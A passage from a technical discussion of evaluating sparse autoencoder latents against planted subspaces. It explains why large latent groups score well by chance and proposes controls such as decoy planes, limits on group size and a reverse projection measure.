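The main objection to scoring groups of latents is that a large enough group scores well even if the SAE has learned nothing. Any 128 linearly independent directions span a 128-dimensional space, so the principal angles between their span and every planted plane are zero. Smaller groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. A random $n$-dimensional subspace of a $D$-dimensional space captures, on average, a share $n/D$ of the squared length of any fixed direction. In 128 dimensions, eight unrelated latents would capture about 6% of the squared length of a direction in a planted plane, and 64 would capture half. Picking the best eight from a dictionary of 512 would raise the 6%.

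This weakens the GPT-2 result. The unstable latents there had an effective rank (a smooth count of the dimensions they occupy) of about 500 out of 768. That is lower than the roughly 620 for equally large sets of stable latents, but a random 500-dimensional subspace would already contain 65% of any other run's directions. The classifier is better evidence, because a large shared subspace alone wouldn't let it tell unstable latents from the others.

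The control is to apply the same procedure to unrelated directions. Gerasimov and colleagues did this in their synthetic test by comparing the overlap between runs with that of random subspaces. In a planted benchmark, the experimenter can also score the same SAE against decoy planes, which are random planes that were never put into the data. The experimenter has to repeat the selection of latents for each decoy. If the SAE does about as well on the decoys as on the planted planes, the group score is not evidence that it learned the planted planes.

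Limiting the size of the group also helps, as Bhalla and colleagues do by allowing only a few more latents than the manifold has dimensions. So does running the comparison in reverse, to see how much of the latents lies inside the planted plane:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} \lVert V^{T} w_j \rVert^2,$$

where $G$ is the group and $w_j$ are its decoder directions. For the eight latents around the circle this is 1. For 128 directions spread evenly over the whole space it is $2/128$, or 1.6%, although their span contains the plane.

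Neither check measures when the latents fire, so a group that covers the right plane could still respond to other features. The planted data record which inputs have no hue, and the latents for a circle of hues should not fire on those inputs.
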